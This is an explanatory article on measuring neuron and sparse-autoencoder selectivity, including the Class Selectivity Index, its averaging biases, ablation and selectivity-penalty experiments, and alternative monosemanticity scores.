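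The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no neuron that responds almost exclusively to one concept, and the best neurons were statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks. Because the measure is based on rankings, it doesn't show how many patients with a given diagnosis a neuron would pick out; even the neuron with the most information about a code may contain very little information about it.

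## Comparing layers and networks

Studies that use the Class Selectivity Index usually compare whole layers or networks, so they have to reduce thousands of scores to a few numbers. Leavitt and Morcos average over the units in each layer, then average the results over layers:

network score = (1/L) Σ_l [(1/U_l) Σ_u CSI_u],

where L is the number of layers and U_l is the number of units in layer l. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) combines scores in the same way.

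Averaging over all units at once can give a different result from averaging by layer, because later layers tend to have more units. The CIFAR-10 network that Morcos and colleagues studied has eleven convolutional layers, with 64 feature maps in each of the first two and 512 in each of the last three, which together contain 55% of all the maps. If the maps in those last three layers had a mean index of 0.60 and those in each of the other eight layers had a mean of 0.20, averaging over all maps at once would give 0.42, while averaging by layer would give 0.31. The drawback of averaging by layer is that a map in the first layer counts eight times as much as one in the last.

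The output layer would distort this average. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct class an average probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly. Each output unit then scores 0.98, only because the classifier is accurate. Counting the output as a twelfth layer would raise the network's score from 0.31 to 0.36, although the layer has only ten units. Outputs before the softmax can also be negative, and the formula doesn't work for negative values.

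### How dead and rarely firing units distort an average

Suppose 60 units in a layer of 100 score 0.50. If the other 40 fire on a handful of scattered images, they score about 0.99 each by chance, and the layer averages 0.70. If those 40 are dead instead, they score 0 and the layer averages 0.30. With 20 of each, the two distortions cancel out:

| Units in the layer | Mean CSI | Median CSI | Dead | Fire on a handful of images |
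|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 60 ordinary, 40 scattered | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0% | 40% |
| 60 ordinary, 40 dead | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% | 0% |
| 60 ordinary, 20 scattered, 20 dead | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |

The median would not solve this problem, because it would be 0.99 or 0 if either kind of unit made up more than half the layer.

The size of the evaluation set also affects the average, because a unit that looks dead on a small set may fire on a larger one. Suppose the 40 units each fire at random on one image in 100,000, and the data set has 1,000 classes of equal size. On 10,000 images, about 90% of these units look dead and the layer averages 0.34. On 50,000 images, about 60% look dead and the same layer averages 0.46. On 1.3 million images, practically all of them fire and the average is 0.69.

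A layer average is hard to interpret without a histogram of the scores, the share of dead units, and the number of images that activate each unit. Recomputing the average with shuffled labels also helps, because the 40 scattered units would still score about 0.99.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* has a good example of a histogram with a reference point, though it plots the paper's own score rather than the Class Selectivity Index. A dashed line at 0.02 marks the score of a neuron whose activation energy is spread equally over all 50 clusters of inputs. The histogram includes only neurons that the paper counts as specialised, so it doesn't describe a whole layer.

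### Selectivity rises with depth

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues compared the distribution of scores at different depths in their CIFAR-10 network and in a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, and found that scores rose with depth in both. They noted that this agreed with two earlier findings that don't rely on the index. Bau and colleagues had found that units in later layers were more selective for concepts labelled by people, and Alain and Bengio had found that a linear classifier could identify the class more accurately from later layers.

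Later layers probably represent classes more directly, but shrinking feature maps could also account for part of the rise in the index, because averaging over positions dilutes a small feature less in a smaller map. In the CIFAR-10 network, the maps shrink from 32 × 32 positions in the first two layers to 4 × 4 in the last three. A unit with an activation of 10 at one position in every image of one class, and 0.1 everywhere else, would score 0.05 in the first two layers and 0.76 in the last three.

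The same trend could appear if units in later layers fire on fewer images, because rarer firing raises chance scores. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the typical chance score rises from about 0.03 for units that fire on half the images to about 0.23 for units that fire on 1%. Dead units would contribute to the trend only if they were more common in early layers. The number of classes can't explain the trend, because the same labels apply to every layer.

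### Batch normalisation and mutual information

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's weighted sums so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within a minibatch. The network then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation and compared the feature maps of four networks of each kind. Many maps were highly selective in the networks without it, while maps in the networks that used it were much less selective but had more mutual information with the class.

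Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(A; C) = H(C) − H(C | A).

H(C) is the uncertainty about the class before you know the activation, and H(C | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once you know it. For classes with probabilities p_c, H(C) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c. For ten equally common classes, H(C) is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, which is the most information any unit could provide about the class.

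Changing a single constant can move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 1 for every image of the first class, 2 for every image of the second, and so on up to 10. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU silences some of these classes:

| Constant | Classes that activate the unit | CSI | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 3.32 |
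| −5 | 5 | 0.64 | 2.16 |
| −9 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Morcos and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that batch normalisation encourages units to carry information about several classes rather than one. But a change in firing rates could produce the same result. Before the learned constant is added, batch normalisation would put the example unit close to the second row, because half of its weighted sums would be above zero. Networks without batch normalisation may have more units in the lower rows. Comparing units with similar firing rates would help separate the two explanations.

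Dead feature maps can't explain why selectivity was lower with batch normalisation. They occurred in the networks without it and score 0, so they make the difference in average CSI look smaller than it is among live maps. They also have no mutual information, so they could account for some of the difference in that measure. The number of classes was the same throughout.

A unit that fires on a few images from different classes hardly raises a layer's average mutual information. On ImageNet's validation set, a unit that fires on five images from five classes has a CSI of 0.99 but only 0.0008 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 9.97. However, a unit whose five firings all come from one class has only 0.0010 bits, so real but rare features would hardly raise the average either.

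### Memorisation in self-supervised encoders

*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to study networks that learn without labels. One of the training methods in the study, SimCLR, teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, such as crops or recoloured versions, and different outputs for different images.

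ClassMem and UnitMem are two scores calculated for each unit. ClassMem is the CSI computed on training images instead of test images. UnitMem uses the same formula but treats every training image as its own class, with the activation averaged over ten altered copies of the image. A UnitMem of 1 means only one image activates the unit.

The main comparison used two versions of ResNet9, a small convolutional network. One was trained with SimCLR and the other with labels. To make them comparable, Wang and colleagues stopped training the second network once its accuracy was similar to the first's. They scored both on 10,000 CIFAR-100 training images, 100 per class. In the SimCLR network, average UnitMem was higher than average ClassMem in every layer. In the network trained with labels, ClassMem rose sharply in later layers, where most units had higher ClassMem than UnitMem.

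The result for SimCLR means little by itself, because the difference in the number of classes raises UnitMem relative to ClassMem. UnitMem treats the data as 10,000 classes of one image each, while ClassMem uses 100 classes of 100 images. For example, a unit might have an activation of 1 on all copies of a random half of the images and 0 on the rest. It hasn't memorised anything, but its UnitMem is 0.33 and its ClassMem is typically about 0.11.

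The reversal in the other network is more surprising. A unit's average activation for a class can't be higher than its activation on the class's top image. If both scores came from the same non-negative activations, ClassMem could exceed UnitMem by at most 0.02 in this experiment, and only if the unit responded almost equally to every image in the class. A larger gap would have to come from how the scores were computed. The published formulas average over altered copies of each image for UnitMem but not for ClassMem, which may contribute to the gap. The contrast between the two networks is still informative because both used the same images and class sizes.

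Rare firing directly raises a unit's UnitMem score. A unit that fires with equal strength on a fraction s of a large set of images scores about (1 − s) / (1 + s), whether or not it has memorised any of them.

This weakens a check by Wang and colleagues, who asked whether high scores could come from features that many images share, such as wheels. They computed UnitMem on 1,000 images of cars from STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A wheel detector should score close to 0 on these images, but the highest score in the last layer was 0.87. Wheels are therefore unlikely to explain that score, but a less common feature could, since a unit that fires equally on 7% of the cars, perhaps those seen from behind, would also score 0.87.

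A layer's average can hide large differences between its units. In the same experiment, with images from all ten classes, average UnitMem rose only from 0.37 in the first layer to 0.41 in the eighth, but individual scores within every layer ranged from close to 0 to more than 0.83.

This study also involved a dead unit, which the researchers trained on a single image for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to test UnitMem. The unit's score rose from 0 to 0.011, which they counted as successful detection of memorisation. But if the unit had learned to fire only for that image, it would have scored 1. A score of 0.011 means its strongest response was only about 2% above its average response to the other images.

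### ConvNeXt V2 and later comparisons

In *ConvNeXt V2*, Woo, Debnath and colleagues (2023) adapted a convolutional network to learn by filling in hidden parts of images. When they trained the original version this way, they found many dead or saturated feature maps, mainly in the layers that temporarily expand the number of channels. They added global response normalisation, which scales each channel according to how its response compares with the other channels'. After further training with labels, accuracy on ImageNet was 84.6% with the normalisation and 83.7% without it.

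The two versions have similar CSI histograms for the early blocks of layers, but the histograms diverge from about the middle of the network onwards. In the deepest layers, the original version's histogram has one peak and the new version's has two, with more channels that respond to many classes. Comparing mean CSIs could miss this difference completely, because a layer with half its units at 0.1 and half at 0.5 has the same mean as one with every unit at 0.3.

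Dead and saturated maps score close to 0, but they were a problem in the original version, so they are unlikely to explain the extra low scores in the new one. Differences in firing rates could contribute, and so could negative values, since the blocks' outputs don't pass through a ReLU. Both versions were scored on the same 1,000 classes.

More recent studies of monosemanticity have used other scores. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) examined neurons in Pythia, a family of language models, using a score based on how sparsely a neuron responds. It compared the neurons' average scores on inputs with and without a given feature, such as a particular programming language. Like the CSI, this method compares averages, but a neuron could score highly just because it rarely fires.

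Dravid and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes in 2026, do not treat monosemanticity as having a fixed formal definition. They predicted that "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other models, would become more selective than the remaining neurons as models grow. A network average is a poor test of a prediction like this. If a tenth of the units rose from 0.40 to 0.70 while the rest fell from 0.40 to 0.37, the average would still be 0.40.

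## Testing whether selective units matter

A high Class Selectivity Index describes how a unit responds but doesn't show whether the network uses that response. A unit could fire on every peacock and nothing else, but if the next layer multiplied its activation by weights close to zero, removing the unit would have almost no effect. Researchers have tested whether selective units matter by removing units from trained networks, training networks to be more or less selective, and following selective units through training.

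### Removing one unit at a time

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation at one value for every input, which lets researchers measure how much worse the network performs. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues set single units or whole feature maps to zero and recorded the change in test loss. They compared this change with each unit's selectivity using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

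In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did little damage. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, highly selective maps mattered no more than the others. Mutual information also predicted importance poorly.

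On CIFAR-10, the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may also exaggerate the correlation. Selectivity rises with depth, but removing units did more damage in early layers than in later ones, so a combined ranking could show a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer.

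Units that fire rarely could push the correlation in the same direction. They tend to score high by chance, and setting a unit to zero changes nothing on images where its activation was already zero. The earlier example unit, which scored 0.99 by firing on five random images, can affect at most five predictions when removed. Dead units have the opposite effect, because they score 0 and removing them does no damage.

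The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. In a test on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their average activation harmed performance more than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in their main experiments. A unit that rarely fires is also usually at zero, whereas fixing it at its average would make it slightly active on every image.

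### Damage to particular classes

Average accuracy over all test images can hide severe losses on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from convolutional networks trained on large image data sets. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on some classes fell significantly. Leavitt and Morcos report that the damaged class in that study was not always the one the unit preferred, and that gains on other classes often offset the losses.

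Suppose removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on five of 1,000 equally common classes. That alone lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. If accuracy also rises by 0.1 points on each of the other 995 classes, overall accuracy barely changes, although the network has become much worse at recognising those five classes.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes and some not at all.

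For rare features, even accuracy on a single class can be too coarse a measure. If white peacocks make up 1% of the peacock images, removing a unit that fires only on them can lower accuracy on peacocks by at most one percentage point. With 1,000 classes of equal size, it can affect only one image in 100,000 in the whole dataset. Testing whether the unit matters would require measuring accuracy on white peacocks alone.

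Evidence from language models is also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite Dalvi and colleagues (2019), who found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective units. They also cite Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), who got equivocal results when they removed a well-known neuron that responds to the sentiment of product reviews.

### Redundant units

A unit can also look unimportant because another unit does the same job. Suppose two units both fire on every peacock and nothing else, and the network needs only one of them to recognise a peacock. Removing either unit alone does no damage, but removing both makes the network miss every peacock. Testing the units one at a time would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use peacock detectors.

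One remedy is cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units and tracks how accuracy falls. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) chose the order of removal using measures of the information in each neuron. According to Leavitt and Morcos, its single-unit tests agreed with the earlier finding that selectivity doesn't predict importance, but its cumulative tests suggested that selectivity is beneficial.

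Scores for single units can mislead even when researchers remove units in groups. Amjad and colleagues point out that mutual information gives high importance to both neurons in a redundant pair. They also describe the reverse case, in which neither neuron alone carries information about the class but the two together determine it.

Units with no class selectivity can still matter. Suppose a network uses two units to distinguish two equally common classes. In the first class, both units are active on half of the images and both are off on the rest. In the second, each image activates exactly one unit, the first on half of the images and the second on the other half. Each unit is therefore active on half of the images in each class, so its CSI and its mutual information with the class are both 0. Yet the two units together always identify the class, and removing either would reduce the network's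 accuracy to chance.

Morcos and colleagues compared whole networks by cumulatively ablating units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best were also more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. If networks that generalise well spread their information over more units, single-unit ablation will be least informative for the networks that generalise best.

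### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has another limitation, as Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore added selectivity to the loss that the network minimises during training:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI

The first part is the usual classification loss. In it, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the second part, μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity, averaged by layer. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

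If α is −1 and the mean selectivity falls from 0.35 to 0.22, the loss falls by 0.13. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to about 0.57 would lower the loss by the same amount, so the penalty is fairly strong.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. These are their main results for negative α:

| Network and data | Change in mean CSI | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
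| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need most of the class selectivity they normally learn, and that raising the index doesn't improve them.

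Rewarding selectivity could harm accuracy simply because units die, or because they reach a high score by firing on very few images. ResNet20 did develop more dead units, but accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLUs, which eliminated dead units.

To test the second possibility, they counted the images that activated each unit. At α = 0.7, ResNet20 had lost five points of accuracy, but most of its units still responded to more than 80% of the images. Rare firing therefore doesn't explain the early losses. The count is a rough test, though, because a feature map has a non-zero average if it is active at even one position. A map could respond faintly to most images and strongly to only a few.

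At larger positive values of α, ResNet20's units fired more rarely, and the index agreed less with precision among the top images. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 unit that responds to only ten images, all of cats. The unit has a CSI of 1 but a precision of 0.11 among its top 1,000 images, because the other 990 have an activation of zero and only about a tenth of them show cats.

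The effects also varied with layer depth. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers raised accuracy in ResNet18 and made little difference in ResNet20. The same penalty in the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity seems more useful, or at least less harmful, near the output.

### Combinations of units

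A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 on every horse and 2 on every ship, while a second has 2 on every horse and 3 on every ship. Each unit scores 0.20. But subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1 for horses and −1 for ships. Adding 1 to both values, so that neither is negative, gives 2 and 0, which scores 1. The next layer could easily use this difference.

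Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the selectivity penalty only rotates the representation. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching linear combinations of units in two networks. Its distance measure is unaffected by rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty only rotated the representation, the distance between a penalised and an ordinary network should therefore be no larger than the distance between two penalised ones. It was significantly larger at every penalty tested except the weakest one in ResNet18.

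This shows that the representations differ by more than a rotation, but not that class selectivity has fallen. In the other, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for a set of perpendicular directions that maximized selectivity, using one set of images to find the directions and another to score them. The recoverable selectivity was higher than that of the single units, as expected, but it fell as the penalty grew. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, perhaps because they are so close to the output.

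The penalty probably reduced class selectivity, but some of the reduction could come from a higher background. Adding 1 to every activation in the horse example more than halved the score without removing any information about the class. Leavitt and Morcos shifted each direction's lowest activation to zero before scoring it, which would undo a constant added after the ReLU. A constant added before the ReLU is harder to undo because it also lets through responses that the ReLU would have set to zero. That could lower even the recoverable score while giving the next layer more information.

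### Robustness to altered images

In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, also from 2020, the same two researchers used the penalty to study how selectivity affects accuracy on distorted images. They tested ResNet18 and ResNet20 on versions of Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with distortions such as blur and noise. Lower selectivity raised average accuracy on the distorted Tiny ImageNet images by up to four points. Some of that gain came from higher accuracy overall, but the ratio of accuracy on distorted images to accuracy on undistorted ones also improved for 12 of the 15 types of distortion.

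Lower selectivity made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes from the network's gradients. The outputs of less selective networks also changed more when the input changed slightly, which helps explain the vulnerability. Whether selectivity is harmful therefore depends partly on the kinds of input changes the network has to handle.

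The researchers also measured dimensionality, the share of a layer's possible directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in its activations. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality throughout ResNet20 and in the early layers of ResNet18. Adversarial attacks changed the early layers' activations along many more directions than ordinary distortions did. The researchers suggest that high-dimensional representations may make a network easier to attack, but the experiments don't establish that they do.

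### Selective units early in training

In a summary of this work, Meta AI (2020) asked why networks learn class selectivity if they don't need it to perform well. Ranadive and colleagues looked for an answer in 2023 by tracking ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet, computing the index on the 50,000 validation images after every epoch.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 batches of images. It then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective units in the early layers of a trained network are left over from this initial phase.

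They also tested whether the network relied on these units more early in training. At different points in training, they removed channels from one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the damage. In the first and third modules, removing selective channels did more damage early in training than later. The pattern was less clear in the second module. The damage from random removal stayed roughly constant.

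Even in the early epochs, when the selective channels were more important than they would be later, removing them first did less damage than random removal in all three of these modules. In the last module, removing the most selective channels first did more damage than random removal throughout training. Rare firing could explain part of the difference between the two orders of removal, because the channels with the highest scores may be active on few images. Comparing channels with similar firing rates would test this.

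Ranadive and colleagues also applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules from different points in training. With a very strong penalty (α = −20), networks penalized from the start learned much less well, but those penalized only from epoch 1 or epoch 5 onwards performed almost as well as ordinary networks. With α = −1, the starting point made little difference.

The researchers describe the first epoch as a critical period, but a further experiment shows that the damage isn't permanent. A network trained with the penalty throughout had not recovered even after 60 epochs. When they switched the penalty off after the first four epochs, the network regained its lost accuracy by about epoch 20. The network seems to need some time to learn without the penalty, though not necessarily at the very beginning.

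It is also unclear whether the harm comes from the loss of selectivity itself. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs lowered accuracy too, and both interventions made the network predict a few classes too often. Any strong additional goal might disrupt early learning. An equally strong penalty on something unrelated to class selectivity would be a useful comparison.

Ranadive and colleagues speculate about the reason for the early peak. Early in training, the early and late modules represent images in very similar ways, which suggests that the network behaves almost like a single linear layer. Class-selective features in early modules could then pass almost directly to the output and serve as a crude shortcut. As training continues, the modules become less alike, and the early ones may no longer need to identify classes. This explanation fits the timing of the peak.

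### What the tests say about monosemanticity

None of these experiments shows that monosemantic units are harmful or useless, because they measured how selective units are for classes. A monosemantic curve detector already scores close to 0 on the index, so penalising the index does little to remove the detector.

Units selective for simpler features may be important. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita's 2018 study of units that prefer edges at particular orientations. Contrary to the pattern for class selectivity, removing the most orientation-selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones, and networks with more orientation selectivity also tended to generalise better.

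The tests also provide little evidence about features in superposition, because ablation and the selectivity penalty act on single units. Even the search for selective combinations of units used perpendicular directions, which can't match a full set of overlapping feature directions.

Researchers have more recently questioned whether selectivity should be the main criterion for understanding a neuron. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten neurons in the image encoder of a CLIP model, with labels such as "fire", "sailboat" and "puppies". The selectivity score is related to d-prime rather than the CSI, so it accounts for the spread of activations. All ten neurons scored at least 0.999 out of 1.

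Other measures clearly distinguished the neurons. Bocini measured causal impact by setting each neuron's activation to zero and, separately, doubling it, and recording how far the model's final representation of an image moved. The average movement ranged from about 9% of the representation's length for the mushroom neuron to about 37% for the fashion-model neuron. Robustness, which measures how well a neuron's response survives noise, shuffled image patches and adversarial changes, ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. People recognised the concept in between 20% (puppies) and 87% (fire) of a neuron's strongly activating images.

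This shows well that neurons with near-identical selectivity scores can differ greatly, but Bocini chose the neurons for their high selectivity, so their scores were bound to be similar. The thesis also reports that an average of selectivity, causal impact and robustness predicts human recognition better than selectivity alone. Selectivity hardly varies among these neurons, so it is a weak predictor to compare against, and with only ten neurons the correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

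Bocini's test of causal impact has one advantage for rare features over the average test loss used by Morcos and colleagues, which is that it uses only images that show the concept, so the concept's rarity doesn't reduce the result. A white-peacock unit that had no effect on 99,999 images out of 100,000 could still have a large measured impact. But a larger movement in the representation doesn't necessarily change the network's predictions, so it would be worth measuring accuracy on the same images too.

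## Choosing a measure for sparse features

A sparse-autoencoder latent usually outputs exactly zero when its feature is absent, so background activation seldom lowers its Class Selectivity Index. The bigger risk is a score near 1 that means very little.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, and a latent fires with activation 1 on 10 images in class A and on one image in each of 10 other classes. Its mean activation is 0.2 for class A and about 0.0002 across the other 999 classes, so its CSI is 0.998. Its coverage of class A is 0.20, so its coverage-weighted CSI, the product of the two, is also about 0.20. Half of the images that activate the latent come from outside class A, but none of these numbers measures that share. Shuffling the labels wouldn't detect the problem either, because the latent's preference for class A is real.

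### Class purity

Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its dominant class, the class with the most activating images. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use a plain and a weighted version:

plain purity = activating images in the dominant class / all activating images

weighted purity = total activation on the dominant class / total activation on all images

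Plain purity is the latent's precision with the threshold at zero. The example latent's plain and weighted purity are both 10/20 = 0.50 because it always fires with the same strength. If it fired three times as strongly on class A as elsewhere, its weighted purity would be 30/40 = 0.75.

When all classes have the same number of images, weighted purity is the dominant class's share of the latent's total activation. If the dominant class also has the highest mean activation, this share rises with the CSI, so both measures rank latents in the same order and weighted purity adds no information to the CSI. However, weighted purity makes it easier to see how much of the activation comes from other classes.

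Plain purity adds information because it does not depend on how strongly a latent activates. But it works only if latents are exactly zero when off. If the example latent had even a faint background activation on every image, its plain purity would fall to 50/50,000, or 0.001.

Jacquier and colleagues measured purity in Top-k autoencoders, which keep the *k* largest latents for each image and set the rest to zero. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image networks: CLIP, SigLIP2 (which also learns from images paired with text) and a vision transformer (ViT) trained with labels. The last three columns give the average plain purity on ImageNet's validation set:

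| k | Images per latent, on average | Highest purity possible for that many images | CLIP | SigLIP2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 195 | 0.256 | 0.220 | 0.285 | 0.244 |
| 64 | 391 | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.127 |
| 128 | 781 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.188 | 0.065 |

The second and third columns are calculations. Each class has only 50 images, so a latent that fires on 195 images can't have a purity above 50/195. The average purity can exceed this limit because some latents fire much less often than others. Doubling *k* halves the limit, so purity in this table would probably fall even if the latents stayed equally coherent.

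Broad features suffer most. A perfect dog detector that fires on all of ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds has a purity of about 0.008.

Purity can only be interpreted alongside the number of activating images. A latent that fires on one image has a purity of 1, and one that fires on two random images has a purity of at least 0.50. For 20 random images, the typical value is 0.05, so the example latent's purity of 0.50 is strong evidence of a class preference.

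Jacquier and colleagues mainly aimed to improve the autoencoders. One of their methods penalizes latents that are active before the top-*k* selection but aren't selected. It raised plain purity for the ViT at *k* = 32 from 0.244 to 0.384, with almost no change in reconstruction quality. They applied the penalty only to latents selected for at least one image in the current batch. Without that restriction, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514 in one of the CLIP autoencoders. Average purity excludes dead latents, so it could rise even if a training method left nearly a third of the dictionary dead.

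### Class selectivity in aircraft images

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a related idea to photographs of 70 families of aircraft. A convolutional network identified the family correctly in 92.2% of test images. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the network's last feature maps, treating each of the 49 positions in an image as a separate patch.

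What Sharma calls class selectivity isn't the CSI. It uses the 50 patches that most strongly activate a latent and consists of two numbers: the share of patches from the most common aircraft family, and the entropy of the families, which is 0 when all 50 come from one family. Sharma reports both for eight latents:

| What the latent mostly responds to | Most common family | Share of top 50 patches |
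|---|---|---|
| Rear landing gear, sometimes engines | Boeing 737 | 1.00 |
| Landing-gear struts, parts of the fuselage and engine area | Dash 8 | 1.00 |
| Wings and the area near the engines | Boeing 747 | 1.00 |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | DH-82 | 0.98 |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream | 0.90 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes, sometimes noses | DHC-1 | 0.78 |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737 | 0.78 |
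| Fairings under the wing, parts of the fuselage | A330 | 0.36 |

The first two latents have perfect class selectivity but respond to several parts of the aircraft. The airliner-window latent has a simpler description but a lower score, because many aircraft families have such windows. In autoencoder latents, as in ordinary units, higher class selectivity therefore does not always mean greater monosemanticity.

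These results don't show how well the CSI works for sparse latents. Sharma's share avoids the main biases of class means, because a faint background and thousands of zeros can't affect it as long as the latent has 50 strong activations. But it doesn't measure coverage or include any response below the top 50. A latent with a share of 1.00 might fire more weakly on many other families, and it might miss most Boeing 737s. The 50 patches also aren't independent, because two photographs could supply all of them.

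Sharma's choice of which latents to inspect, an earlier step, was biased against rare features. Sharma ranked latents by their mean activation over the top 50 patches and inspected the first 100. A latent with an activation of 1 on 20 patches and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.4, so it would rank below a latent that reaches 0.5 on all 50. Sharma then picked the eight latents by hand for being interpretable and varied, so we can't use them to estimate how common class-selective latents are.

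Blurring the patch that activated one of the eight latents, along with the neighbouring patches, changed 22.0% of the classifier's predictions, while blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5%. Setting the latent to zero at every position changed none. The latents therefore activate on regions that affect the predictions, but the classifier doesn't depend on any single latent.

### Comparing distributions instead of means

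In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared language models with their autoencoders, using labels such as parts of speech and news topics. They argue that means can hide differences in how a neuron's activations are distributed. Their score is √(JSD / log₂ *k*), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the activation distributions for *k* concepts. When the concepts are equally common, this divergence is the mutual information between activation and concept. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average score on news topics was 0.366 for the model's own neurons and 0.709 for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. The autoencoder also scored higher on the other four data sets. However, Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept. A latent that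 fires on a single token therefore scores 1, which could inflate the autoencoder's average.

### The MonoSemanticity Score

A latent for night scenes or woven textures needs a measure that doesn't use class labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity Score (MS), which measures how similar a latent's activating images are to one another:

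MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. *a*ₙ is the latent's activation on image *n*, rescaled to range from 0 to 1. *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images *n* and *m*, which are lists of numbers produced by a separate image network. A pair gets full weight only if both images activate the latent strongly.

The example latent fires on 20 images, which form 190 pairs. In 45 of these pairs, both images belong to class A. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and all others 0.3, the score is (45 × 0.9 + 145 × 0.3) / 190 = 0.44. Half of the images belong to class A, but only 24% of the pairs are entirely within it, so the ten other images lower the score a lot.

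The formula in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of all image pairs, active or not, which would give this latent a score of practically zero. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides by the sum of the weights, as above. Only the second formula fits the scores of up to 1 that Pach and colleagues report for sparse latents.

Pach and colleagues tested the score on CLIP, measuring image similarity with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. In every layer they examined, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in autoencoders with as many latents as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 in autoencoders 64 times as wide.

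The best score is a poor guide to a whole dictionary, though. A wider autoencoder has more chances of producing an extreme score, and two near-identical photographs are enough to give a latent a score of about 1. In one type of autoencoder, scores across all latents rose as the dictionary widened to four times the layer's width and then fell, and the widest dictionary scored lower overall than the one with no extra latents.

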